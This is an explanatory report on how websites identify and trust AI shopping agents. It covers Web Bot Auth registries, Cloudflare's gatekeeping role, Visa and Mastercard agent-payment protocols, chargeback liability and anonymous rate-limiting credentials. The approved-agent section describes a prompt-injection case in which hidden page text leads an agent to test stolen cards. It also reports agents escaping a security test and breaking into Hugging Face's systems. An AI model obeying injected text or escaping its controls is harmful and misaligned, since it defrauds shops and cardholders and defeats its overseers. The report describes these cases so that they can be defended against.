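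A registry is a text file in which each line gives the address of a card or key directory, or contains a whole card. Anyone can host one, for instance on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a site can follow several. *Registry* (Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci, 2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, describes registries as "Opinionated curation. Not a single root of trust." The people who maintain each registry choose its entries, and the sites that use it trust their choice. A hotel trade association could list booking agents whose operators it has vetted, and a university library could list research tools.

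Registries might not make standing more visible. The draft lets a maintainer put the list behind a login, which protects a company that doesn't want to reveal its customers but may also prevent an operator from finding out whether it is listed. An appendix describes how a maintainer could notify subscribers when an entry changes. The notice contains the agent's address and either "put" or "delete", with no place for a reason. Sites could learn within seconds that a registry has dropped an agent without learning why.

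The proposal is still an individual draft, its main privacy section is a placeholder, and the main protocol has to change before a signed request can point directly to a card. For now, sites that want a ready-made list will mostly use one from their security provider.

### The gatekeeper objection

Critics worry that a few network companies will decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare's reach makes this plausible. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that 45% of the Fortune 500 are paying Cloudflare customers, so an agent that Cloudflare declines to list may meet the same obstacle at many large companies. A site can overrule Cloudflare's classification, but that takes staff who understand the rules, and many sites will probably keep the defaults.

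Volume thresholds hurt small agents most. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare finds bots in a sample of its traffic and would miss quieter ones. Agent Community writes that the programme has volume thresholds and that Cloudflare removes entries whose traffic stops. An agent that someone runs on her own server to order groceries and check train times might send 60 requests on a busy day. Even if it signs every request correctly, it would fall far short of such a threshold. A new company needs access to attract customers, but it also needs customers to generate the traffic that would get it listed.

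Cloudflare also has several interests in the outcome. Its engineer Meunier co-writes the standard, and the company keeps a directory and sells the filtering that uses it. It rents out browsers to agents and classifies that service itself. The companies behind the bots also pay it. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* reports that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said OpenAI pays for hints about which pages have changed. Prince expects products of this kind, including small payments from agents, to become perhaps the largest part of the business within ten years. None of this shows that Cloudflare favours its partners, but a rejected competitor would find it hard to rule out favouritism, especially when the dashboard doesn't give the reason for the rejection.

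The protocol itself needs no gatekeeper, since anyone with a domain can publish keys and any site can check a signature without asking Cloudflare. This gives the woman with the grocery agent a stable identity she didn't have before, which a shop can choose to recognise. In most deployments, though, a proxy in front of the site checks signatures, according to Rijo. The shop may never see hers unless the proxy provider passes the result on or offers a rule for agents that are not on the provider's list.

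Sites also set their own policies on agents. Prince said on the same earnings call that some customers want as many agents as possible, others want to keep them away, and Cloudflare serves both. A provider that wrongly blocked useful agents would annoy the first group, who could move to Akamai or another competitor. That risk limits what Cloudflare can do to a popular agent, but it does little to protect one that few people use, because a shop does not notice the sales it loses when such an agent is blocked.

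Competing registries are the most promising way to limit Cloudflare's control over which agents are trusted, because they would let an industry group, or a group of small operators, vouch for agents that Cloudflare's programme overlooks. Google's part in the main protocol and Amazon's in the registry draft also make it harder for Cloudflare to shape the rules alone. But a registry only helps an agent if sites or their providers read it, and the draft doesn't require them to. Cloudflare is also organising a coalition on the users behind agents, which plans to take its proposals to the IETF. The coalition's members were unnamed as of 8 November (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

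Someone has to select which agents to trust, because an operator with a bad record can move to a new address. The objection is therefore much stronger against how Cloudflare selects than against selection itself. Publishing the reasons for rejections, allowing appeals and adding a route for low-volume agents would answer much of it. Cloudflare has said it will make verification more transparent, and it plans to ask operators for evidence that they have controls to hold their users accountable. That requirement is sensible for companies with many customers but awkward for the woman with the grocery agent, who is its only user.

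Her case also shows that a site can be less likely to accept an agent whose user is easier to identify. Nobody else uses her agent, so its signature identifies her almost as directly as a login would. A large operator's agent is far more likely to be on the list, even though the customer using it is much harder to trace from its signature.

### An approved agent with a harmful instruction

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) raises another objection, which applies however fairly the lists are kept. It argues that the new identity layer will show who is visiting a site but not whether the site should let them in. The argument is easiest to test on an agent that has passed every check.

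Suppose a shopping agent is on Cloudflare's list of signed agents, and a shop admits signed agents whatever their bot score. A customer of the agent has bought 300 stolen card numbers and wants to know which still work, so he tells the agent to buy a cheap item with each. Every request has a valid signature, the operator is honest, and its agent card correctly describes an agent that acts when a user asks. Unless the agent refuses, it reaches the checkout 300 times. If he had written his own script instead, the shop's rule against low bot scores would probably have blocked it. The listing makes the attack easier because the shop accepts proof of the agent's identity in place of the bot score check.

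The shop could have avoided this by exempting signed agents from the bot score but not from its other limits. A limit of three failed payments per account per hour would slow the attack immediately. Limiting failed payments from any one agent would also help if the man spread his attempts over many accounts, though it could lock out the agent's other customers. Both limits depend on what the agent does, so they would work without a signature.

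Asking agents to state their intentions would not solve the problem either. Prince suggests that sites might charge an agent less if it explains why it came, for example by telling a travel site that it is planning a Hawaii holiday for a family of four. An agent whose user wants to copy the site's prices could say the same thing. A signature covering the statement would prove that the agent made it, but not that it was true.

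An operator's good reputation doesn't guarantee that its agents will behave well, either. In July 2026, according to Observer, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from an internal security test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were part of an experiment, not the consumer product on Cloudflare's list, but a site that trusted them because OpenAI ran them would have been wrong.

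Despite this objection, identity is of some use against bad intent. After the attack on the shop, the shop can use the signatures to trace the agent to its operator, which can look up which customer ordered the attack, close his account and prevent a repeat. With an anonymous script, the shop would have had only an IP address at a cloud company. The operator also has a reason to act, since Cloudflare can remove its agents from the list. Identity therefore helps mainly after an attack, and only if the operator keeps good records and answers complaints.

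Now suppose the customer is innocent. He asked the agent to find cheap headphones, and it visited a page with hidden instructions to try the stolen cards. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because an agent can mistake text on a page for instructions from its user. The shop receives the same 300 signed requests from the same listed agent, perhaps through an account in the customer's name. The operator's logs might show that the instructions came from the page, not the customer, but the shop can't see those logs through the signature or the listing.

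## Proving a shopper's permission: Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard want agents to give shops some information about what their customers asked for, which a shop cannot learn from an agent's valid signature and place on a list. Both networks build on Web Bot Auth and add signed data about the customer and the payment. Their schemes are relevant to premise 2, that a site can tell which user an agent served and what that user permitted.

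Card networks are well placed to prove a shopper's permission. A CDN can identify the company behind an agent, but a card network already connects the shop with the bank that issued the customer's card, and that bank knows who the customer is. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare's account of its work with both networks, describes this link to the cardholder's identity as the networks' contribution.

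### How Visa approves an agent

Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, on 14 October 2025. According to Visa (2025), an agent that follows the protocol gives the shop up to three kinds of information: that it is a trusted agent looking for product details or trying to buy, whether its customer already has an account or history with the shop, and, optionally, payment data.

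The operator must first get its agent into Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for payments by AI agents. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets these agents but did not give its criteria or say whether it charges for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, part of a guide for shops that covers both networks, describes certification in more detail. The agent must confirm the customer's identity, get explicit authorisation before it buys anything, use tokens instead of real card numbers, record accurately what the customer asked for, and follow privacy rules. A shop can't observe most of this, so it has to trust the network's vetting.

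VentureBeat writes that each approved agent receives a signing key. Mastercard says the operator creates the key pair itself and registers only the public key, which is safer because nobody else holds the private key. Each network initially hosts its own key directory, whereas operators under plain Web Bot Auth publish keys on their own domains. A key's presence in Visa's directory therefore also shows that Visa approved the agent.

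A shared directory makes it harder to follow one agent over time. Meunier and Major want sites to recognise an agent by the address of its keys, but Mastercard's sample request uses the address of Mastercard's own directory, so every agent that used it would look the same. Mastercard instead tells shops to store the key ID with each order as the agent's identifier, but that ID changes whenever the operator replaces the key.

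### From the product page to the checkout

Suppose a customer asks his agent to buy a particular pair of headphones for no more than $80. He has already linked his Visa card to the agent's platform, proved his identity there and allowed the agent to buy for him. Visa has given the platform a token, a number that stands in for his card number, so the agent never handles the real one.

The agent starts by requesting the product page. Its signature covers the shop's domain name and the page's path, and has the tag "agent-browser-auth", which means the agent is browsing. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes validating this signature as the shop's main task. The shop or its CDN runs the usual Web Bot Auth checks, using a key from the network's directory. Lohe and Allen's list and Mastercard's checklist also require that the signature last no more than eight minutes, that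 its nonce (a one-time value) not have appeared in that time, and that its tag match what the agent is doing.

These rules are much stricter than those of Web Bot Auth, which makes the nonce optional and recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. Headers copied from a log a day later won't work, and a copy sent within seconds fails if the original has already arrived. Implementers may still get the rules wrong. Mastercard's own sample request has a lifetime of 60 minutes, so a shop that followed Mastercard's checklist would block it.

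Next, the agent sends the shop a small data object containing an ID token, a statement signed by Visa that identifies the customer. The object can also include device or location data. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the description that accompanies its sample code, customers may also agree to share a loyalty number, email address or phone number. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, the next part of the guide, explains how the shop checks these details. The nonce in the object must match the one in the request's signature, and the same agent key must verify both. The shop then verifies Visa's signature on the ID token and checks that the token has not expired. If the customer already shops there, the shop can find his account, give him the member price and credit his loyalty points.

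At the checkout, the agent signs again with the tag "agent-payer-auth". It types the token into the ordinary card fields and sends a second signed object with a hash of four values: the card number, expiry month, expiry year and security code. The shop hashes the values it received in its form and compares the two results. A mismatch may mean that a malicious script altered the form or that the agent made a typing error, and Mastercard tells shops to decline the payment. If the hashes match, the shop's payment processor sends the token to Visa, which exchanges it for the real card details, and the issuing bank approves or refuses the payment.

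The basic protocol lets an agent leave the body of its request unsigned. The hash partly makes up for this, but it covers only the card details. It doesn't cover the headphones, their price or the delivery address, so the shop can't use it to prove that the agent ordered this item for this address. Shops that take orders through a programming interface instead of a form can receive a complete signed payment object. In some purchases, this object arrives without a signature on the request itself. Mastercard then lets the shop skip the nonce comparison, which ties the payment to that request.

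Tokens would also hinder the man with 300 stolen card numbers. An approved agent may pay only with tokens, and to get them he would have to convince the agent's platform that he was authorised to use each card. This protection depends on the agent following the network's rules, because the shop's form still accepts ordinary card numbers.

### A vetted agent's word

Visa tells shops they can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". That claims more than the signatures in this purchase show, because the customer didn't make any of them. The operator signed the requests with its key, and Visa signed the ID token. The tag shows whether the agent was browsing or paying, but not that the customer wanted these headphones or had set a limit of $80.

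In the pharmacy example, Anna would show a certificate from an agency that had checked how she works, along with reliable proof that she was collecting for Mr Okafor, but the pharmacist would still have no note from him. Visa's vetting makes it more likely that the shopper sent the agent. The payment token is further evidence, because the cardholder had to authorise the agent before the platform obtained the token. Neither shows that the shopper approved this particular purchase.

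Visa has a stronger method in its Agentic Ready programme, which helps banks prepare for payments by agents. Visa reports that all completed transactions in the European part of the programme used Payment Passkeys. A passkey is a private key on the user's device, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Visa says each transaction is linked directly to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction, which is much closer to a note from Mr Okafor. Because the user has to take part, the method suits an agent that asks before buying better than one that shops overnight.

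Mastercard tells shops to keep their standard fraud detection running, and Visa's head of growth told VentureBeat that the protocol supplements traditional bot management. Both statements support the rival claim that agent identification only adds another score. But Lohe and Allen announced plans for a ready-made rule that shops could use to let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass other bot protection.

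### Mastercard's agentic tokens

Mastercard launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, more than five months before Visa published its protocol. It is based on a payment credential called an agentic token. Mastercard registers and verifies an agent and gives it a unique identity before letting it pay with these tokens, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, by Mastercard's chief digital officer (Fourez, 2025).

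An agentic token stands in for a card number and belongs to one registered agent. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained* adds that it has limits for each session and each shop. Mastercard's guide describes tokens restricted to a single use, a certain shop, a maximum amount or a certain time. The customer who wants headphones might give his agent a token for one purchase of up to $80 at one shop that day. If hidden instructions on a page then tricked the agent into ordering a $600 camera, the payment should fail even if the shop suspected nothing. The limit would not stop the agent from buying the wrong headphones for $75.

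Mastercard also forbids agents from paying with a card the customer has saved at the shop, even when they are logged in to the customer's account. With a saved card, the issuing bank couldn't tell that an agent was buying and couldn't apply its controls for agent purchases. Mastercard relies on agents to follow this rule. An unregistered agent that logs in with the customer's password might still use the saved card, and the purchase would look to the bank like the customer's own.

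Mastercard's Acceptance Framework, introduced in October 2025, covers the shop's side. The shop's CDN checks the Web Bot Auth signature, and the agent enters a version of the token that fits ordinary card fields, so a small shop does not have to write new code. Mastercard's guide gives a single tag, "Agent-pay-auth", for both browsing and paying, but Lohe and Allen describe separate browsing and paying tags for both networks. A shop that looks for the tags from only one of these sources could fail to recognise a registered agent.

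Shops that do more integration work can also receive purchase intent data. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* describes this data as a record that the agent registers with Mastercard before the purchase. It includes the items, quantities and prices, the shop, the total, the delivery details and the authorisation's expiry time. The shop compares its cart with this record before taking payment. If the record lists one pair of headphones for $75 and the cart contains two, the shop can refuse the order.

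This comparison catches mistakes made after the agent writes the record. It can't catch a misunderstanding in the record, because the agent also writes the summary of the customer's instructions. If a customer asked for headphones that fit his phone and the agent chose a pair with the wrong plug, the cart would still match the record exactly.

### Verifiable Intent

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, an open specification it developed with Google to provide better proof of what the customer wanted. It links the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the outcome of the purchase in one record. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that the record is meant to serve everyone involved if a dispute arises.

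The record is a chain of signed credentials, each building on the one before. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists a chain of three among the things a shop should test. Each party can pass limited authority to the next, and someone checking the chain can trace the permission back to its source. The record is tamper-evident because changing a signed instruction breaks its signature. If the customer authorised $80, the agent can't later change that to $800 without detection.

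Such a record could reveal a lot about a person, so Verifiable Intent uses SD-JWT, a format that allows selective disclosure. The signed document contains hashes in place of the sensitive details. Its holder gives each party only the details that party needs, and the recipient hashes those details to confirm that they match the signed document. For example, a bank could check the spending limit without seeing the shopping list, and the shop could check the items without seeing the customer's other instructions.

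This specification is the most direct answer so far to the second half of premise 2, but it is at an early stage, and Mastercard describes it as version 0.1. Google, IBM and several payment companies are partners, and in March Mastercard expected to add the specification to Agent Pay within months. Even a finished version could prove only which instructions someone signed, not that the customer had read them carefully or that the agent interpreted them sensibly.

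### The two schemes compared

| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets the agent | Visa, through Intelligent Commerce | Mastercard, through Agent Pay registration |
| What the signatures cover | The shop's domain and the page, the customer data, and a hash of the card details | Much the same |
| What the shop learns about the user | An identifier issued by Visa and, with consent, details such as an email address or loyalty number | An identifier issued by Mastercard and, with deeper integration, what the user meant to buy |
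| What the issuing bank learns | From the token, that an agent is paying | From the agentic token, that a registered agent is paying |
| What evidence survives for a dispute | Signatures, token data, and a record of the user's consent and when it expires | Signatures, token data, the purchase intent record and, where available, a Verifiable Intent credential |

The evidence is available later only if the shop stores it. Mastercard advises shops to keep the agent's key ID, the customer's identifier, the nonce, the stated intent, and the agent's searches and page views with every order. A log of this kind can show whether the agent looked at the right product. Mastercard's sample record, for a blue T-shirt, covers just over five minutes, from the agent's first search at 10:24:30 to the customer's confirmation at 10:29:45.

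Both networks also give the shop an identifier for the customer, which Web Bot Auth leaves out to protect users' privacy. Mastercard tells shops to use the identifier only for its intended purpose, but this rule is not a technical barrier.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

A cardholder who objects to a payment can ask the issuing bank to reverse it. If the bank agrees, it normally takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. Mastercard's guide says that both networks apply their existing chargeback rules to purchases by agents, and that shops may not require customers to give up their right to dispute those purchases.

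Those rules assume that a person decided to buy. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) works out how they apply to agents. The outcome depends mainly on what the cardholder claims and how the payment was made:

| What the cardholder claims | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| "I never authorised this", about an agent in a network's programme | The issuing bank, if the payment was authenticated and used a token |
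| "I never authorised this", about an agent that entered ordinary card details | The shop, unless the cardholder confirmed the payment through 3-D Secure, the bank's check for online purchases |
| "My agent bought the wrong thing" | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched the instructions and its own product listing |

Chargeflow sells chargeback services to shops, so it benefits when they worry about disputes, but its account of who pays mostly follows the ordinary rules for online sales. The third row is the hardest case because the customer with the wrong headphones did authorise a purchase, the card was valid, and the shop sent what the agent ordered. According to Chargeflow, the card networks' rules do not make the agent's operator liable, even though its software made the mistake.

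*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. Chargeflow describes the October edition of Visa's rules, which requires agents to obtain the cardholder's consent, buy only within the cardholder's criteria and use the right token. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

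So the customer with the headphones probably can't recover the money by saying that the agent chose them. He could still complain if the shop had described them wrongly, as he could if he had placed the order himself. The rule also seems to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions, even though another rule forbids agents to do so. Visa has changed who is responsible for an agent, but neither network appears to have changed how a dispute works. Visa has not added a separate dispute procedure for agents or explained how banks should weigh the new rule. Chargeflow cites a legal analysis from May 2026 that found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules.

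Consumer law may limit what such a rule can do. In the United States, Regulation Z defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A person who deliberately lets an agent buy things has arguably given it authority, at least within the limits they set. Regulators have not yet applied the definition to AI agents. Chargeflow reports that the British Treasury's consultation on agent payments closed on 6 October 2026, and that it had published no response by 16 November.

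American Express, which both issues cards and runs its own network, announced in April 2026 that it would cover eligible cardholders for losses when a registered agent makes a mistake. This protects the user much better than Visa's rule, but American Express didn't explain in the announcement how it treats the shop.

Better evidence does not always help the user. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* retells an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and re-check their bags. The ticket is useless, yet it satisfies every instruction. A perfect record of those instructions would help the airline or travel site prove the purchase was authorised, and the traveller would have to pay.

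Each dispute matters to a shop even when it wins the money back, because Visa monitors how many disputes and fraud reports each shop has. In the United States and several other regions, a shop can enter the monitoring programme if these exceed 1.5% of its online Visa sales and number at least 1,500 a month. A dispute over an agent's mistake counts like any other. A shop could therefore protect its record by restricting the accounts of customers whose agents cause disputes.

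### Pilots and live payments

Many of the announcements describe what customers will be able to do rather than payments that have happened. Mastercard's wider rollout began in September 2025, when Citi and US Bank cardholders entered a pilot. By November, according to Eco, Mastercard had extended Agent Pay to all its cardholders in the United States. The extension made their cards eligible, but it doesn't show how many people had used them with an agent.

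Mastercard also reports live transactions in several markets, including Thailand with Krungthai Card and Latin America with Santander. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that in March 2026, Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework. According to KYE Protocol's *Agent purchasing*, both companies describe it as a pilot rather than a commercial rollout.

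Visa released the specification and sample code for its protocol in October 2025, when agents could already apply. In April 2026, Visa (2026) announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection through which businesses can accept payments from agents. It was in pilot with six named partners, including Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Mastercard's guide gives June 2026 as the target for general availability, but Chargeflow still listed it as a pilot in November.

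Visa expanded Agentic Ready worldwide in the same month. Banks in the programme test payments by agents with live cards and real shops, though Visa describes the environments as controlled. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* counts more than 30 issuing banks but only four merchants in one set of live agent transactions. These transactions show that the payments can work, but with so few merchants they reveal little about how shops in general will treat agents.

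ChatGPT Wallet could bring the networks' tokens to many more people. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. At first, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US cards can use it. They approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID, after seeing the shop, items, amount and delivery details. If any of these change, the wallet requests approval again. These approvals make it much easier to establish what the user permitted, but under its terms, OpenAI does not fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

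Visa's and Mastercard's material includes an Adobe figure showing that AI-driven traffic to American shopping sites rose 4,700% in a year. The figure counts visits, not purchases, and VentureBeat points out that much of this traffic comes from agents that browse and research without buying anything.

### Which user, and what the user allowed

The networks can establish the first half of premise 2 quite well in a payment. If a registered agent presents an ID token and the shop checks it, a card network has vouched for the customer's identity, which is much better evidence than a password that anyone could have typed. Evidence for the second half varies more. An agentic token can show how much the agent was allowed to spend and where, and an intent record can show how the agent interpreted what it was supposed to buy. A passkey confirmation or a Verifiable Intent credential comes closest to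 showing what the customer approved.

Agents outside the programmes offer none of this. Mastercard names OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, open-source agents that people run themselves, and expects them to arrive without network credentials. It advises shops not to block them for that reason alone and to apply the usual checks for online card payments. The woman's own grocery agent is in this group. Her shop may let it buy, but will have no signed proof that she sent it.

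Even registered agents do many things that the payment schemes do not cover. Visa's tags distinguish only between browsing and paying, but a customer's agent might also log in, change the delivery address, write a review or start a return. Mastercard suggests that shops link each login to both the customer and the agent. It also recommends OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. A shop could then let an agent read past orders but not request refunds. But each shop has to build and enforce these permissions itself, and Mastercard's examples all concern shopping. A forum or a professional network usually has no card payment to attach a customer's identity to.

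Proof that a user approved a purchase may not cover everything the agent does during the same visit. Suppose an agent buys a lamp on a marketplace with a valid token and its user's explicit approval, then sends the seller 20 messages in a minute to ask about delivery. The marketplace can prove that the user approved the lamp, but the payment record contains nothing about the messages. If the marketplace suspends accounts for spam, it could suspend the user's account because the messages came from it.

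## Telling apart the users behind one agent

The marketplace in that example knows whose account sent the messages, but sites often don't have that information. Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the user, so all the customers of a cloud agent share its operator's signature. When one of them misbehaves, the site can tell which company's agent was involved but not which customer was using it.

### One assistant, four clients

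Cloudflare illustrates the problem with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. In Biometric Update's retelling, a bank and a shop both have trouble with her clients, though neither has any complaint about Ezra herself. The bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through her, but it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. When a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who authorised the order because it dealt only with Ezra.

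The story comes from Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker, a product director there. VPNs and other proxies have long caused the same trouble on a smaller scale, and a site could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. According to Rijo's account of the paper, this stops working once most traffic comes from agents. Agents on the user's own computer mostly avoid the problem because they use the user's connection, and Becker treats them separately.

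A shared rate limit can slow users down even if nobody misbehaves. Suppose a site allows each signed agent 60 requests a minute, and 300 people are using one agent there at the same time. Split evenly, that gives each person one request every five minutes, so a booking that takes 20 requests would take more than an hour and a half. If one person's tasks use 59 of the 60 requests, the other 299 people have to share one request a minute.

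The site could raise the limit to 18,000 requests a minute, enough for 60 from each customer. But then one customer could send nearly 18,000 a minute whenever the others were idle. The site also doesn't know how many of the agent's customers are visiting. The IETF draft on anonymous bot authentication describes a provider with many subscribers, only a few of whom use a given site. It concludes that a limit on the whole provider would not be effective there, but limits on individual subscribers would.

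### Hashed User IDs

Cloudflare's first remedy uses information the site already has. In March 2026, Lee announced Hashed User IDs, fixed identifiers that let a site follow one account across different IP addresses. When someone logs in or signs up, Cloudflare converts the main credential in the request, such as the user name, into a string that doesn't reveal it.

The identifier is specific to one domain. If someone logs in to a bank and a bookshop with the same email address, the two sites get different identifiers and can't match them to find a shared customer. The identifier doesn't give either site any new names, because each already knows who its account holders are.

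According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* documentation, a site can use the identifier to look up the IP addresses, locations, devices and browsers an account has used, and then write a rule to log, challenge or block that account. Only large customers can use the feature, and they have to turn it on. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard for investigating accounts this way. Biometric Update reports that since November the tools have also flagged whether a personal agent made a login or sign-up request. That flag could help an honest user whose agent would otherwise set off an "impossible travel" alarm.

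A visitor who only reads pages has no Hashed User ID, because there is no credential to convert. Cloudflare's fraud detections also focus on login and sign-up requests, so they are better suited for catching stolen passwords and fake accounts than for catching an agent that logs in normally and then sends a seller 20 messages.

Hashed User IDs don't quite solve Ezra's case either. When her client guesses passwords, each attempt contains the user name of the account he is trying to enter, so the hashed ID identifies his victim. If the bank blocks that ID, the victim loses access and the client tries another user name. The bank can see which accounts are under attack, which is useful, but not which of the four clients is responsible. The identifier works much better when a client abuses his own account.

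### Trusted Agent Delegation

Becker's paper proposes that agents supply the missing information themselves. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity credential World ID, call this proposal Trusted Agent Delegation. It starts from Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". So the bank should be able to recognise Ezra's clients, serve them and hold them accountable as if each had come in person. The bank should also be able to hold Ezra accountable, since an agent can do things no user could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

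The proposal defines four levels of user identification. A site would choose the level according to the risk of what the agent is trying to do.

| Level | What the site receives | What the bank could do about the password guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Judge only the agent as a whole |
| Session | An identifier that ties the requests in one session to one running copy of the agent | End that session, though he could start another |
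| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party, which links his sessions | Block him on later visits through the same agent |
| Unique | An identifier from a third party that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise him even if he switches to another agent |

Even identification at the session level would help Ezra's other clients, because the bank could stop the attack without banning Ezra. With identification at the account level, the bank would no longer have to rely on the user name in the login form, because the operator's identifier would stay with the attacking client while he tried one victim's account after another.

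The second part of the proposal is reputation. With a stable identifier, a site can build up trust in a good customer even when her agent's traffic looks automated. It can also notice users who keep changing identifiers to avoid having a history. New customers have no history either, so the site would need to tell them apart from users returning under a new identifier, which is difficult without the unique level.

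The third part is accountability. A site would report misuse to the agent's operator, which would have to act against the few customers responsible, much as email providers act on spam reports. The bank might report that session 4182 guessed passwords at 14:05, and Ezra would look up the client and stop working for him. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, cited by Biometric Update, 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

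The spam comparison also suggests that an innocent customer could lose the agent as well as the account. The operator relies on the site's report of misconduct, which may be wrong, and has a strong reason to drop the customer quickly because its own verified status may be at stake.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity are inviting agent builders, payment companies and firms that check identities to form a working group. The group plans to study existing protocols and hold side meetings at the IETF, but has given no timetable. Both companies would benefit if sites adopted the proposal, because Cloudflare sells the tools that would act on the identifiers and Tools for Humanity issues a credential that would satisfy the highest level. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, says World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person.

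### Limiting a user without naming them

A site doesn't need to know who a person is to keep them from using too much of its capacity. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a Cloudflare post by two of the company's engineers, including Meunier, explains how an agent could prove that its user is within a limit without identifying the user.

It builds on Privacy Pass, an existing system of single-use tokens. The user's software picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, which signs it without being able to read it. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. This is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. When the software later presents the number and signature, the site checks that the signature is valid and that the number hasn't been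 used before. Even the issuer can't tell which user the token came from.

An agent's operator would limit each customer to, say, 100 tokens an hour. The operator has a reason to be strict, because an issuer could stop trusting an operator that hands out too many. In the earlier example, each of the 300 users would have their own allowance, so one person's heavy use would no longer slow down the rest.

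These tokens have a serious weakness, though. Once an attacker has 100 of them, the site can refuse a particular request but can't cancel the remaining tokens. Cloudflare therefore proposes to combine two newer designs. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let someone prove many times that they hold a valid credential, up to a fixed limit. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) carry a balance that a site can reduce. If a user wants her agent to order a pizza, the combination would work like this:

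1. **Issue.** She logs in to the agent's platform, and an issuer gives her agent an ARC credential that it can use once at each site.
2. **Presentation.** The agent proves to the pizzeria's site that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. In return, the site issues an ACT token with, for example, 12 credits.
3. **Spending.** With each request, the agent presents its token and proves that enough credit remains. The site deducts the cost and sends back a new token with the lower balance and a new random number.
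4. **Blocking.** If a request is clearly part of an attack, the site doesn't send a new token. The agent has already used the old one, so it has nothing left to present.

The site can deduct more credits for suspicious requests. If a menu page uses one credit and a failed login uses four, a password guesser with 12 credits can fail three times. An honest user who starts with the same 12 credits and mistypes her password once still has eight left.

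The site must not see the balance, or it could use an unusual number to recognise a returning visitor. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a balance of 12 is valid, the agent hides its binary digits, 1, 1, 0 and 0. It then proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that 8 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 equals the hidden balance. A negative balance can't be written this way. The mathematics also lets the site deduct an amount from the balance without seeing it.

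This privacy has a price. From Cloudflare's measurements, one can work out how much server time 1,000 requests would take, including the cost of issuing the credentials:

| Method | Server time for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| The faster kind of single-use token | About 0.16 seconds |
| ARC | About 0.74 seconds |
| ACT | About 1.8 seconds |

These amounts are small for one user, but they add up on a busy site. An agent that uses ACT must also wait for each new token before sending its next request, which slows down agents that would otherwise open several pages at once.

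Anonymous credentials hide less in practice than in theory. Cloudflare noted in April 2026 that a site may still connect visits through IP addresses, cookies, timing or the state of an account. Logging in identifies the account anyway, so the credentials are most useful before login, for instance when an agent compares prices at 20 shops where its user has no account.

### Who vouches for the user

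*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a July 2026 draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, divides the work of deciding who gets a credential between two kinds of organisation, called anchors and moderators. An anchor already knows the user, perhaps because she has an account there or has paid for something, and gives her an endorsement. A moderator controls access to a site and decides which anchors to trust. It gives her its own credential in exchange for the endorsement, and can later upgrade or downgrade that credential.

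The moderator learns that one of its trusted anchors endorsed the user, but not which one, provided it trusts more than one anchor. Even if the anchor and the moderator compare records, the design should prevent them from linking the endorsement to its later use.

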